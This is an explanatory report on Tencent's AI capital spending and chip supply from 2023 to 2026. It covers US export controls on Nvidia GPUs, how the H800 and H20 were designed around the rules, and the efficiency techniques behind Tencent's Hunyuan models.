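# Tencent's AI spending and its supply of chips, 2023–2025

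## Tencent, its need for AI chips and the American export rules

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. It owns WeChat (Weixin in mainland China), a messaging and payments app with 1.4 billion monthly users. Between 2023 and 2025 Tencent more than tripled its capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets, to 79.2 billion yuan, or about $11.5 billion. A large part of that went on computers for artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same years the US government narrowed the range of AI chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, could sell to Chinese customers. In explaining the company's spending, Tencent's executives have at different times cited a large stock of chips, more efficient software and a supply shortage.

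Tencent had revenue of 751.8 billion yuan in 2025, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Games brought in 241.6 billion, social products such as music subscriptions and live streaming brought in 127.7 billion, and advertising brought in 145.0 billion. Most of the rest, 229.4 billion, came from a segment that combines payments, consumer loans and wealth products with business services, including Tencent Cloud, the division that rents computing power to outside customers.

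Tencent's operating profit was about three times its capex that year, and it held 107.1 billion yuan more in cash and deposits than it owed in borrowings and notes. It also spent about 73 billion yuan on share buybacks, nearly as much as its capex. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain any shortfall in its AI spending.

Ma Huateng, also known as Pony Ma, co-founded Tencent and is its chairman and chief executive. Much of what Tencent has told investors about chips comes from Martin Lau, the president. Lau left the board in May 2023 (Tencent, *Annual Report 2023*) but was still president in March 2026 (Reuters, *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026*, 2026). James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, and John Lo, the chief financial officer, also answer analysts' questions on quarterly earnings calls.

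### What Tencent does with its chips

Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs are better suited to AI than ordinary processors because AI models consist mainly of multiplications of large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many of these at once.

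Tencent uses AI chips least visibly in its advertising and recommendation systems, but this use brings in money soonest. The systems estimate which advertisement a person will click on, or which video they will watch to the end. Advertising revenue grew by 23% in 2023, and Tencent credited part of the growth to an upgraded AI system for targeting. In 2025 it grew by a further 19%, and Tencent said AI had helped by raising the prices advertisers paid. Tencent's accounts don't isolate what AI added, and in 2023 the company was also opening up new advertising space in its short-video feed.

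Tencent also uses GPUs to train Hunyuan, the family of AI models it launched in 2023. It soon scaled Hunyuan up to around a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output.

Tencent also needs chips for inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer requests. Some of this serves Tencent's own products, such as the chatbot Yuanbao, and some serves cloud customers who rent the GPUs. A GPU that Tencent rents out can't train Hunyuan at the same time, so these uses compete when chips are scarce. Tencent's *Annual Report 2024* links AI investment to continuing returns from advertising and games, and to "longer term value" from AI apps and services for businesses. That gives management a reason to protect the advertising systems' chip supply first.

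The cost of each use is hard to determine. Tencent put the costs and expenses of its new AI products, including Hunyuan and Yuanbao, at 18 billion yuan for 2025, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*. But the investor news service Longport notes that this category excludes AI in existing businesses and the GPUs that serve cloud customers, so the figure doesn't cover all of Tencent's AI spending.

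### What capex measures

Outsiders therefore tend to judge the scale of Tencent's AI computing from capex, which the company publishes every quarter. Capex is easy to confuse with two other figures, capex payments and depreciation. Suppose Tencent records the purchase of a million-yuan server in December, pays the supplier in February and expects to use the server for five years. The million yuan counts as capex in the fourth quarter and as a capex payment, the cash that leaves the company, in the first quarter of the next year. Depreciation spreads the cost over the server's working life, reducing profit by 200,000 yuan a year for five years.

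In the last quarter of 2025, Tencent recorded 19.6 billion yuan of capex but paid out 22.4 billion. Depreciation of property and equipment in 2025 was 26.6 billion yuan, a third of that year's capex. Much of the cost of the recent purchases will reduce profit only in later years.

Capex doesn't closely track the arrival of machines either. The book value of Tencent's property and equipment rose from 80.2 billion to 149.9 billion yuan during 2025. To produce that increase after depreciation, Tencent must have added some 96 billion yuan of assets, more than its capex for the year. It most likely counted some equipment as capex in late 2024, when it recorded 36.6 billion yuan of capex in a single quarter, and put that equipment into service in 2025. Long-term prepayments and deposits fell by 18 billion yuan, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

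Capex is a fairly rough proxy for AI computing. Tencent's definition includes computer equipment, software and data centres, but also land, offices and intellectual property, so a new office tower raises capex without adding any GPUs. Renting computing in another company's data centre adds capacity, but the rent is normally an operating cost or a lease payment, and Tencent lists its lease payments separately from capex payments.

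Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices took about five years to double. A buyer of the newest chips therefore gets more computation for the same money each year, but Chinese buyers did not have access to those chips.

### Why training needs better chips than inference

During training, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token, a piece of text about a word long or less. Software measures how wrong the predictions were, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. This repeats with new text until the model has processed trillions of tokens.

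No single chip can hold a model of Hunyuan's size. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, and an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The parameters alone would fill 25 H100s. Training needs several times more memory, because the system also stores corrections to the parameters and a record of earlier corrections. Engineers therefore spread the model across many chips, and they usually train many copies at once on different text to finish within weeks or months.

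In the usual method, these chips combine their corrections after each step, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. A slow connection leaves expensive processors idle, and one slow chip can hold up the whole group. A company can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, up to a point, but each additional chip draws power, adds traffic between machines and can fail during a run.

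Inference is much easier to divide. Each question to Yuanbao can be answered separately, so Tencent can put a copy of the model on a small group of chips and install more copies as demand grows. The copies don't need to communicate with one another, so they can run in different cities and on different kinds of chip.

Calculation speed also matters less here. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters from memory while doing only a little arithmetic on each. The limit is often memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same processor, but the H200 has more memory of a faster type. IFP, an American think tank, credits that memory for the H200's better performance at inference.

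The distinction isn't absolute. Fast processors help when a model reads a long document, which takes a lot of arithmetic before it writes its first word. They also help when operators process many users' requests together, so that one fetch from memory serves all of them. A very large model also needs several linked chips even to answer one question.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

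Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes them. The government first restricted Nvidia's AI chips before publishing any rule, telling the company on 26 August 2022 that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, according to the company filing in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022).

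The general rule followed on 7 October. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. The second was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The Bureau said it would presume against granting most licences. Its stated concerns were China's military modernisation, including weapons design, and surveillance.

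The A100 only just met both conditions, with a processing score of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 far exceeded them. A chip needed a licence only if it met both, so Nvidia could leave the processor alone and slow the link. Its A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market, had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had good reason to make them, since China had supplied as much as a quarter of its data-centre revenue (Fortune, 2024). Tencent was the first company to order the H800, according to Deng in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*.

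A slower link does hurt training, but the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded within a year that the effect wasn't large enough. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered nearly the same capability for training AI models as the restricted ones. On 17 October 2023 it dropped the communication threshold. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around that threshold. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough to trigger the control, and the A800 and H800 had the same processors as the chips they replaced.

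The Bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a customer could have combined many small chips, each under the limit on processing score, to get the same computing power. The controls now covered data-centre chips with scores between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density was 1.6 or more, and those with scores of 1,600 or more if their density was 3.2 or more. Exporters of chips in these lower bands had to notify the Bureau, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale required a licence.

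Another change directly affected companies like Tencent. The licence requirement now applied worldwide to any buyer headquartered in China, which stopped Chinese firms from getting the chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. The Bureau only asked for public comment on customers who rent computing from cloud providers.

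Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the chips affected. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but the government told the company to apply it to these chips from 23 October. According to TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023), Tencent and other Chinese customers could no longer obtain any AI products from Nvidia. This didn't last long, and by 9 November *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described three new chips for China, of which the H20 was the most important.

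The specifications below come from arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), a personal compilation of manufacturers' data, and are for the fastest version of each chip. The speeds for the H100 and H800 are half the advertised speeds, which are for calculations where half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

| Chip | Speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Restricted for China |
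|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | August 2022; general rule October 2022 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 900 | August 2022; general rule October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H800 | 990 | 3.35 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | April 2025 |

For the H20, Nvidia restored the fast link, which the Bureau no longer measured, and reduced the processor's performance instead. The chip's processing score is 148 times 16, or 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the stricter density limit begins. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, under the 3.2 limit that applied to chips with lower scores.

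This is a severe handicap for training. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and seven H20s at their rated maximums draw about five times as much power. For inference, the H20 can be the better chip. If memory bandwidth is the only limit, an H20 can read all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, about 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. Each pass produces one token for a single user, so the H20 is 19% faster. Patel and colleagues, writing before mass production began, put its advantage in language-model inference at over 20%. The lead shrinks or disappears when the work involves more arithmetic, as with long prompts or many simultaneous users.

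The 2023 rules set no limit on memory bandwidth. The H20 could be sold without a licence until April 2025. The US government then began requiring a licence for the H20 and, according to Nvidia (2025), for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

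## The chip stockpile of 2023 and the spending surge of 2024

In May 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the H800 in China, Ma Huateng answered a question about AI and ChatGPT at Tencent's annual shareholder meeting. Li (2023) reports in *Pony Ma* that Ma had at first thought of AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity for internet companies, but now saw it as something that comes along every few hundred years, like electricity in the Industrial Revolution.

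Ma nonetheless saw no need to hurry. He said that over a long period, "introducing the light bulb a month earlier wasn't that important", as Deng and Jiang translate it in *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*. The key, he said, was a solid foundation of algorithms, computing power and data, "and more importantly, use cases". These remarks are second-hand. AASTOCKS's *騰訊(00700.HK)馬化騰:集團埋頭研發AI但不急於完成* gives the same ranking in Chinese and attributes it to unnamed sources quoted by the news site The Paper.

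On this view, a company needs computing power to compete in AI, but finding good uses for AI matters more than having the most computing power. This was convenient for Tencent, which had over a billion WeChat users to offer products to but no chatbot on the market. Baidu and Alibaba were releasing AI products quickly, and Ma complained that many companies were rushing in order to lift their share prices.

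Tencent bought chips early while taking its time over products, apparently because it understood that waiting was riskier for chips. It could release a chatbot a few months late, but a chip on sale in May might be illegal to export by November. Its capital expenditure was about 8.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2023 and 8 billion in the third quarter alone. John Lo, the chief financial officer, attributed the third-quarter rise to GPUs and servers.

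### What the stockpile was for

On Tencent's earnings call on 15 November 2023, four weeks after the US government announced that it would restrict the H800, Martin Lau said that Tencent had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China. He said its early order of H800s had given it enough chips to develop Hunyuan for "at least a couple more generations", according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Tencent Holdings Ltd*.

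Lau didn't say how many chips Tencent had, and a model generation doesn't require a fixed amount of computation. The next Hunyuan was to be a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token. Such a model needs much less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. Tencent could therefore divide its chips among several moderately sized models or use most of their time on one very large one. Other Chinese companies' stockpiles were easier to estimate. Bloomberg (2023) reported that the startup 01.AI had enough chips for 18 months and that Kuaishou, a short-video company, had stockpiled 10,000 A800s.

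Lau's assurance covered the training of Tencent's own model, but he said on the same call that the chip ban affected Tencent's ability to resell computing on these chips through its cloud services. In May 2026, James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that Tencent Cloud had long lacked enough GPUs to meet outside demand, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*.

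The assurance didn't cover large-scale inference either. Lau planned to look for Chinese suppliers of training chips and to move much of the inference to weaker chips, so that Tencent could keep most of its best ones for training. But Tencent had little chatbot traffic to move yet. It was offering its Hunyuan chatbot to a small, growing group of users, and Lau said a future AI assistant for consumers was at a "very early stage of concept design". He also warned that inference was a real variable cost, one that grows with use. He may well have been right about Hunyuan's training, but investors couldn't tell from that whether Tencent had enough chips for a popular AI product.

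At the annual staff meeting in January 2024, Ma said that Tencent had finally caught up with the first tier of AI companies, or was at least "not too behind". According to Reuters' *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI*, he didn't expect a large application built purely on AI within one or two years, and wanted staff to use Hunyuan to make existing products more efficient. The AI passage in Wallstreetcn's *Ma Huateng* (2024), a long account of the speech, doesn't mention computing power. Ma did tell the cloud division to quickly bring up its products that were "below the surface", apparently meaning those losing money, but he exempted "foundational investments" from that pressure.

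### Spending in 2024

Tencent's spending plans were correspondingly modest. On the November 2023 call, Lo expected operating capex, which includes servers and GPUs, to stay at 3% to 3.5% of revenue in 2024, plus one percentage point if Tencent could get more GPUs. Construction cost about $1 billion a year, and land would add at most another $1 billion. Based on Tencent's actual 2024 revenue, the top of that forecast, including the extra percentage point, construction and land, comes to about 44 billion yuan.

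Tencent spent 76.8 billion yuan ($10.7 billion) on capital expenditure in 2024, up 221% from 23.9 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in 2023, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. In the table, each first-half figure is the annual total minus the third and fourth quarters.

| Period | Capex (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 8.4 | 2.8% |
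| Third quarter of 2023 | 8.0 | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 7.5 | 4.8% |
| First half of 2024 | 23.1 | 7.2% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 17.1 | 10.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 36.6 | 21.2% |

Tencent's capex in the fourth quarter of 2024 was 386% higher than a year earlier, and one and a half times the total for all of 2023. In March 2025 Tencent wrote that it had stepped up its AI spending "a few months ago". That fits the fourth-quarter increase, but spending had already nearly tripled in the first half of 2024.

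The purchases used most of the cash that the business generated that quarter. Tencent brought in 54.0 billion yuan from its operations and paid 39.0 billion for capex. After also paying for media content and leases, it had 4.5 billion left, compared with 51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2023. With 76.8 billion yuan of net cash at the end of the year, Tencent could afford this, but not every quarter while also buying back large amounts of its own shares.

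Some of the money went on land rather than computers. In January 2024 a Beijing planning authority disclosed that Tencent had bought land in the city's Haidian district for over 6.4 billion yuan, Wallstreetcn reported. The plot may account for about 8% of Tencent's 2024 capex. The value of Tencent's land use rights rose by 5.9 billion yuan that year, which is roughly consistent with the purchase.

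The 2024 accounts also suggest that some of the equipment did not go into service until 2025. Tencent added roughly 48 billion yuan of property and equipment that year before depreciation, well short of its capex, while its long-term prepayments and deposits rose by 14.4 billion yuan.

Ma spoke to his staff again on 13 January 2025, two months before Tencent published these figures. This time he said that Tencent would keep investing in its reserves of computing power, according to the paraphrase in Wallstreetcn's *Pony Ma's internal speech exposed! WeChat "blue envelope", video accounts, games* (2025). He also said he hoped every business group would turn large models into products. He still seemed to want computing power for the sake of products, as he had in 2023, but Tencent was now paying far more for it.

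### The reasons management gave

When Tencent published its results on 19 March 2025, it said it had increased spending because it needed computing for its own businesses, to train foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Hunyuan) and to meet "surging demand for inference" from users (*Achieved High Quality Revenue Growth with Sustained Operating Leverage*, 2025). The demand for inference was the biggest change from November 2023, when Lau had talked mainly about having enough chips to train Hunyuan.

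The timing complicates this explanation. Much of the surge in Chinese chatbot use came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Tencent added R1 to its chatbot Yuanbao in February. By then it had recorded the 36.6 billion yuan of capex, so R1's popularity can't have caused those purchases. Tencent said in its results announcement that during 2024 it "prepared for breakout growth in consumer adoption of AI". The purchases of late 2024 therefore look more like preparation for future demand, which came sooner than Ma had expected a year earlier.

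Tencent may also have been stockpiling again. The H20 could still be exported without a licence in late 2024, and Tencent had seen the H800 banned within months of ordering it. When an analyst asked about chip supplies in May 2025, after the H20 was restricted, Lau cited a "pretty strong stockpile" of earlier purchases, according to *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware). Tencent had evidently bought more chips before the restriction than it needed at once.

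Yicai Global's *Tencent Drops Despite Harnessing AI to Drive 68% Surge in Annual Profit* quotes a statement in which Ma named advertising first among the businesses where he expected returns. Advertising was also his best evidence, since its revenue rose by 20% in 2024 and Tencent credited AI with part of the growth. But most of that growth came before the fourth-quarter purchases, so it's weak evidence of what those chips would earn.

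### DeepSeek's model in Tencent's products

DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so other companies can download a model and run it on their own chips. Tencent offered DeepSeek's R1 in its Yuanbao app alongside its own Hunyuan model. Ma said in March 2025 that Tencent had given "careful consideration" to using both its own and open-source models, and compared this to publishing games, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). Tencent's games business has long sold other studios' titles as well as its own.

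One would expect this from someone who ranks use cases above the underlying technology, since Tencent can keep users in its own app even if they prefer another company's model. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model from which it developed R1, on 2,048 H800s. Tencent had a large stock of the same chip and still found it worthwhile to offer DeepSeek's model, so a shortage of training chips is unlikely to be the main reason that Tencent still had a use for R1 alongside its own Hunyuan. Differences in research and engineering are a more plausible explanation, though Tencent hasn't said how many H800s it allocated to Hunyuan.

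Using DeepSeek's R1 saves Tencent the cost of training a comparable model, but Tencent still has to use its own chips to produce every answer. R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight H800s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, while one with eight H20s has 768. DeepSeek's success therefore gave Tencent a reason to buy more H20s, even though many people took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips.

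### How many chips Tencent bought

Tencent doesn't publish the number of chips it buys. The best-known outside estimate comes from Omdia, a technology research firm, which put Tencent's 2024 purchases at about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, according to Fortune (2024). Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Omdia estimated that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, bought about as many as Tencent, while Microsoft bought 485,000 and Meta 224,000. By these estimates, Tencent was one of Nvidia's three largest customers for Hopper chips.

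The ranking is a misleading measure of computing power. TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* reports that the count includes the H20, and Heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* notes that the Chinese companies buy reduced versions, the H800 and H20. Since the United States had restricted the H800 in October 2023, most of Tencent's 2024 purchases were presumably H20s. If all 230,000 were, they could do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 34,000 H100s, but would have the combined memory bandwidth of about 275,000. Meta could buy the H100 freely, so Tencent was far behind it for training, though the two companies' purchases may have been comparable for inference that depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

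Omdia based its estimate on companies' capital spending, server shipments and information from suppliers and distributors, according to Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*. Because capital spending is one of the inputs, the estimate isn't an independent check on how much of Tencent's capital spending went on chips. TechRadar describes the figure as a count of orders, and a company can order chips in one year and receive them in the next. The estimate is good evidence that Tencent bought Nvidia chips on a very large scale in 2024, but it isn't a precise count.

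### The guidance for 2025

Lau told reporters in March 2025 that capex would rise from 12% of revenue to the "low teens", with AI as a key focus, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. Tencent planned to buy back at least HK$80 billion of its shares in 2025, down from about HK$112 billion in 2024. Morningstar, an investment research firm, saw this as a shift towards investing for future growth.

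The guidance was open to interpretation. If revenue grew by 8%, as it had in 2024, 13% of revenue would be 93 billion yuan and 14% would be 100 billion. Morningstar put the guidance at about 90 billion yuan, but in the same note it described the increase as 30%, which would bring spending to 100 billion. Tencent ultimately spent less than all of these figures.

Even annual spending of 100 billion yuan would have averaged only 25 billion a quarter, about a third less than Tencent spent in the last quarter of 2024.

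## The H20 restriction of 2025 and the claim that efficiency could replace chips

Three weeks after Tencent gave its 2025 spending guidance, the US government restricted the H20, probably the chip Tencent had bought most of in 2024. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that the government told it about the licence requirement on 9 April 2025 and told it on 14 April that the requirement would apply indefinitely.

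On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip limits, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In new guidance included in the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best-known AI chips, risked violating US export controls. It also warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. Both of Tencent's obvious substitutes for the H20, Chinese chips and American chips rented abroad, now carried more legal risk.

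The US government partly reversed course that summer. In late July it signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, as Fortune (2025) reported, and began reviewing licence applications, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Some Chinese customers had licences by that call on 27 August, but Nvidia hadn't shipped any H20s under them, so Tencent couldn't plan on buying the chip again. US officials also expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from H20 sales, though they had published no regulation requiring it, according to the fuller text of Nvidia's statement on AlphaStreet.

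### Lau's argument in May 2025

Tencent held its earnings call on 14 May, hours after the new guidance. Kenneth Fong, an analyst at UBS, asked how the H20 restriction would affect capex, AI development and product launches. The online transcript, Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), attributes the answer to Martin Lau.

That transcript misattributes some remarks. At one point "Martin Lau" refers to his answer to an earlier question, but that answer appears under Ma's name. The chip answer is very likely Lau's, since Tom's Hardware also attributed the remark about a strong stockpile to him. It's less clear who said that renting out GPUs was a low priority while they were scarce. The transcript attributes this to Ma, but Lau usually answers such questions.

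Lau said Tencent would use the chips it already owned first for advertising and content recommendation, which bring in money immediately, and then for training. Training needs better chips, but he said Tencent had found that smaller groups of linked chips could produce very good models, so it should have enough high-end chips for "a few more generations".

He expected inference to need more GPUs than training, especially as models began to reason at length and carry out multi-step tasks as agents. Tencent could meet that need with more efficient software, smaller models and other chips, including Chinese ones, legal imports and ASICs, which are built for a narrow range of tasks. He wanted to spend more time on software "rather than just force buying GPUs".

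Tencent had good reason to put advertising first. On the same call, James Mitchell said that AI had raised the share of people who clicked on an advertisement in a feed from about 1% historically towards 3% in some places. In August he said that most of the 20% growth in advertising revenue came from earning more per advertisement shown, mainly because AI had increased clicks (Tencent's *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025)). But he also said that Tencent had scaled up the model behind its advertising system. If Tencent couldn't replace its chips, advertising's growing needs would leave fewer for Hunyuan.

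### Whether smaller clusters refute the scaling law

Lau said Tencent had started to move away from what American companies call the scaling law, which he took to require ever larger training clusters. The law relates a model's prediction error to the total computation used to train it, rather than to the size of the cluster. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found that the error falls as a power of that computation, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11%. A cluster of 2,000 chips running for 100 days can do as much computation as one of 10,000 running for 20.

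Tencent's technical report *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes a model that uses 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. Its 2025 report, *Hunyuan-TurboS*, describes one that uses 56 billion parameters per token and was trained on 16 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each of those parameters, so the second model needed roughly 2.5 times as much computation as the first.

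If Tencent had used 2,048 H800s, as DeepSeek did for V3, and run them at 40% of their rated speed, the main training run would have taken about 31 days for Hunyuan-Large and 77 days for TurboS. Lau's claim is quite plausible for models of this size, even allowing for experiments and failed runs. But if each later model needed 2.5 times as much computation as the one before, the next would occupy the same cluster for six months and the one after that for more than a year. How long "a few more generations" would last depends on how fast the models grow.

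Lau also pointed to post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In one common method, the model generates many answers, software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so a company can spread it over weaker and loosely connected chips. This supports his point about cluster size, though the total computation can still be large.

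Tencent's own researchers still used scaling laws. The Hunyuan-Large team measured how performance scales in models like Hunyuan-Large and used the result to help choose the model's size. In August 2025 Mitchell credited "more effective pretraining and post-training scaling" for improvements in Hunyuan.

Good results from smaller clusters refute the idea that every improvement needs a bigger cluster, but they don't refute the scaling law. A method that trains a model with a third of the computation is worth as much as tripling the number of chips, but a competitor with more chips can use the same method and get further. Efficiency postpones the need for more chips, and a company that can't buy them has to make up for part of the shortage by training for longer.

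### How Hunyuan saves computing

Engineers have more ways to save on inference. The simplest is batching, or handling several users' requests together. An H20 that generates 57 tokens a second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model can generate 570 a second for ten users with the same memory reads. But each token also takes about two operations per parameter, so at 16-bit speed the H20's weak processor reaches its limit at about 18 users, compared with almost 150 for an H100. Batching therefore helps less on H20s, the chips Tencent could most easily buy in 2024, than on H100s.

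Lower numerical precision means storing each parameter in fewer bytes. TurboS has 560 billion parameters, which take up 1,120 gigabytes at two bytes each and 560 gigabytes at one. At the lower precision, the model fits on one eight-H20 server instead of two. Lowering precision introduces rounding errors, and below a certain precision the model's answers get worse.

Both Hunyuan models are mixtures of experts, which reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters per token, and TurboS uses a tenth of its parameters. This design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the server has to keep every expert loaded in case the next token uses it.

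A model also stores a record of the conversation so far, which grows with every token and limits how many users a chip can serve. In Hunyuan-Large, groups of ten attention heads (the components that draw on earlier text) share one record, and so do pairs of neighbouring layers. This sharing shrinks the record to about a twentieth of its usual size. TurboS replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a summary of fixed size, so only 7 of its 128 layers use ordinary attention. It also saves tokens by adjusting how long it reasons to how hard the question is.

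Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. The small model usually does worse on hard questions, but many products don't involve hard questions. In August 2025 Lau said Tencent was using smaller models, which cost much less than its flagship, wherever it could. One of Tencent's smaller models, Hunyuan-A13B, uses 13 billion parameters per token, a quarter as many as Hunyuan-Large.

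These savings can multiply one another, so Lau's example of doubling efficiency was modest. But engineers can use some of them only once. A company that has gone from two bytes per parameter to one can perhaps go to half a byte, but then it has little left to remove.

### Efficiency against demand

Lau said that doubling inference efficiency would in effect double the number of GPUs. That is correct if the amount of work stays the same. Suppose Tencent has 100,000 chips for inference and doubles its efficiency, but reasoning models start using five times as many tokens per answer. Tencent would then need 2.5 times as many chips (5 ÷ 2), or 250,000, to answer the same number of questions. If the number of questions also doubled, it would need 500,000.

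Token use grew, as Lau had anticipated. By the third quarter of 2026, users of WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, were consuming over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布* (2026). That is roughly ten million tokens for each of its just over ten million daily users. Many of these are probably text that the agent rereads at every step, which takes less computing than writing new text. WorkBuddy also runs many models from other developers, and 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, a Chinese commentary on the results, notes that Tencent hasn't said how much of that work it buys from them. Tencent's own chips may therefore handle much less than the total.

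In November 2026 Lau said that efficiency was doubling every year in both training and inference, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). At that rate, efficiency gains would take about two years and four months to offset a fivefold increase in tokens. Demand evidently grew faster than efficiency, because Tencent recorded more capex in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Efficiency hadn't replaced the need to buy equipment.

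### The August assurance and the chips abroad

In August 2025 Lau repeated that Tencent had enough chips to train and keep upgrading its existing models, and many options for inference. He had no definitive answer on whether it could import American chips, because the two governments were still talking. Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model* that in November Lau again told analysts that Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use, though not for all its cloud customers.

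The assurance about training remained true for more than a year. Tencent rebuilt Hunyuan's infrastructure in February 2026. It then released a preview of Hy3 in late April and the finished model in July, followed by a preview of Hy4 in August and the finished model on 4 November. According to Tencent, Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on the Agent Arena leaderboard at its release. The improvement after the rebuild suggests that engineering problems had limited Hunyuan at least as much as a lack of chips.

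But Tencent probably wasn't relying only on the chips it owned in China. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in Japan. Datasection, a Japanese data-centre company, owned about 15,000 chips, and Tencent had access to many of them through an intermediary. Nvidia couldn't sell these chips to Tencent, but the 2023 rules didn't stop a foreign company from buying them and renting out their computing power.

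If all 15,000 were B200s, a standard Blackwell model, they could do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 228,000 H20s, which is close to Tencent's total estimated Nvidia purchases in 2024. Even some of these chips would add greatly to Tencent's training capacity, so Hunyuan's progress in 2026 can't be credited to efficiency alone.

### The rule of November 2026

The US government restricted this kind of rental on 16 November 2026. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of the processing score that the US already used for individual chips.

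An H100 scores 15,840, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 would total 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small experiments without the data centre needing a licence, but not enough for a large training run.

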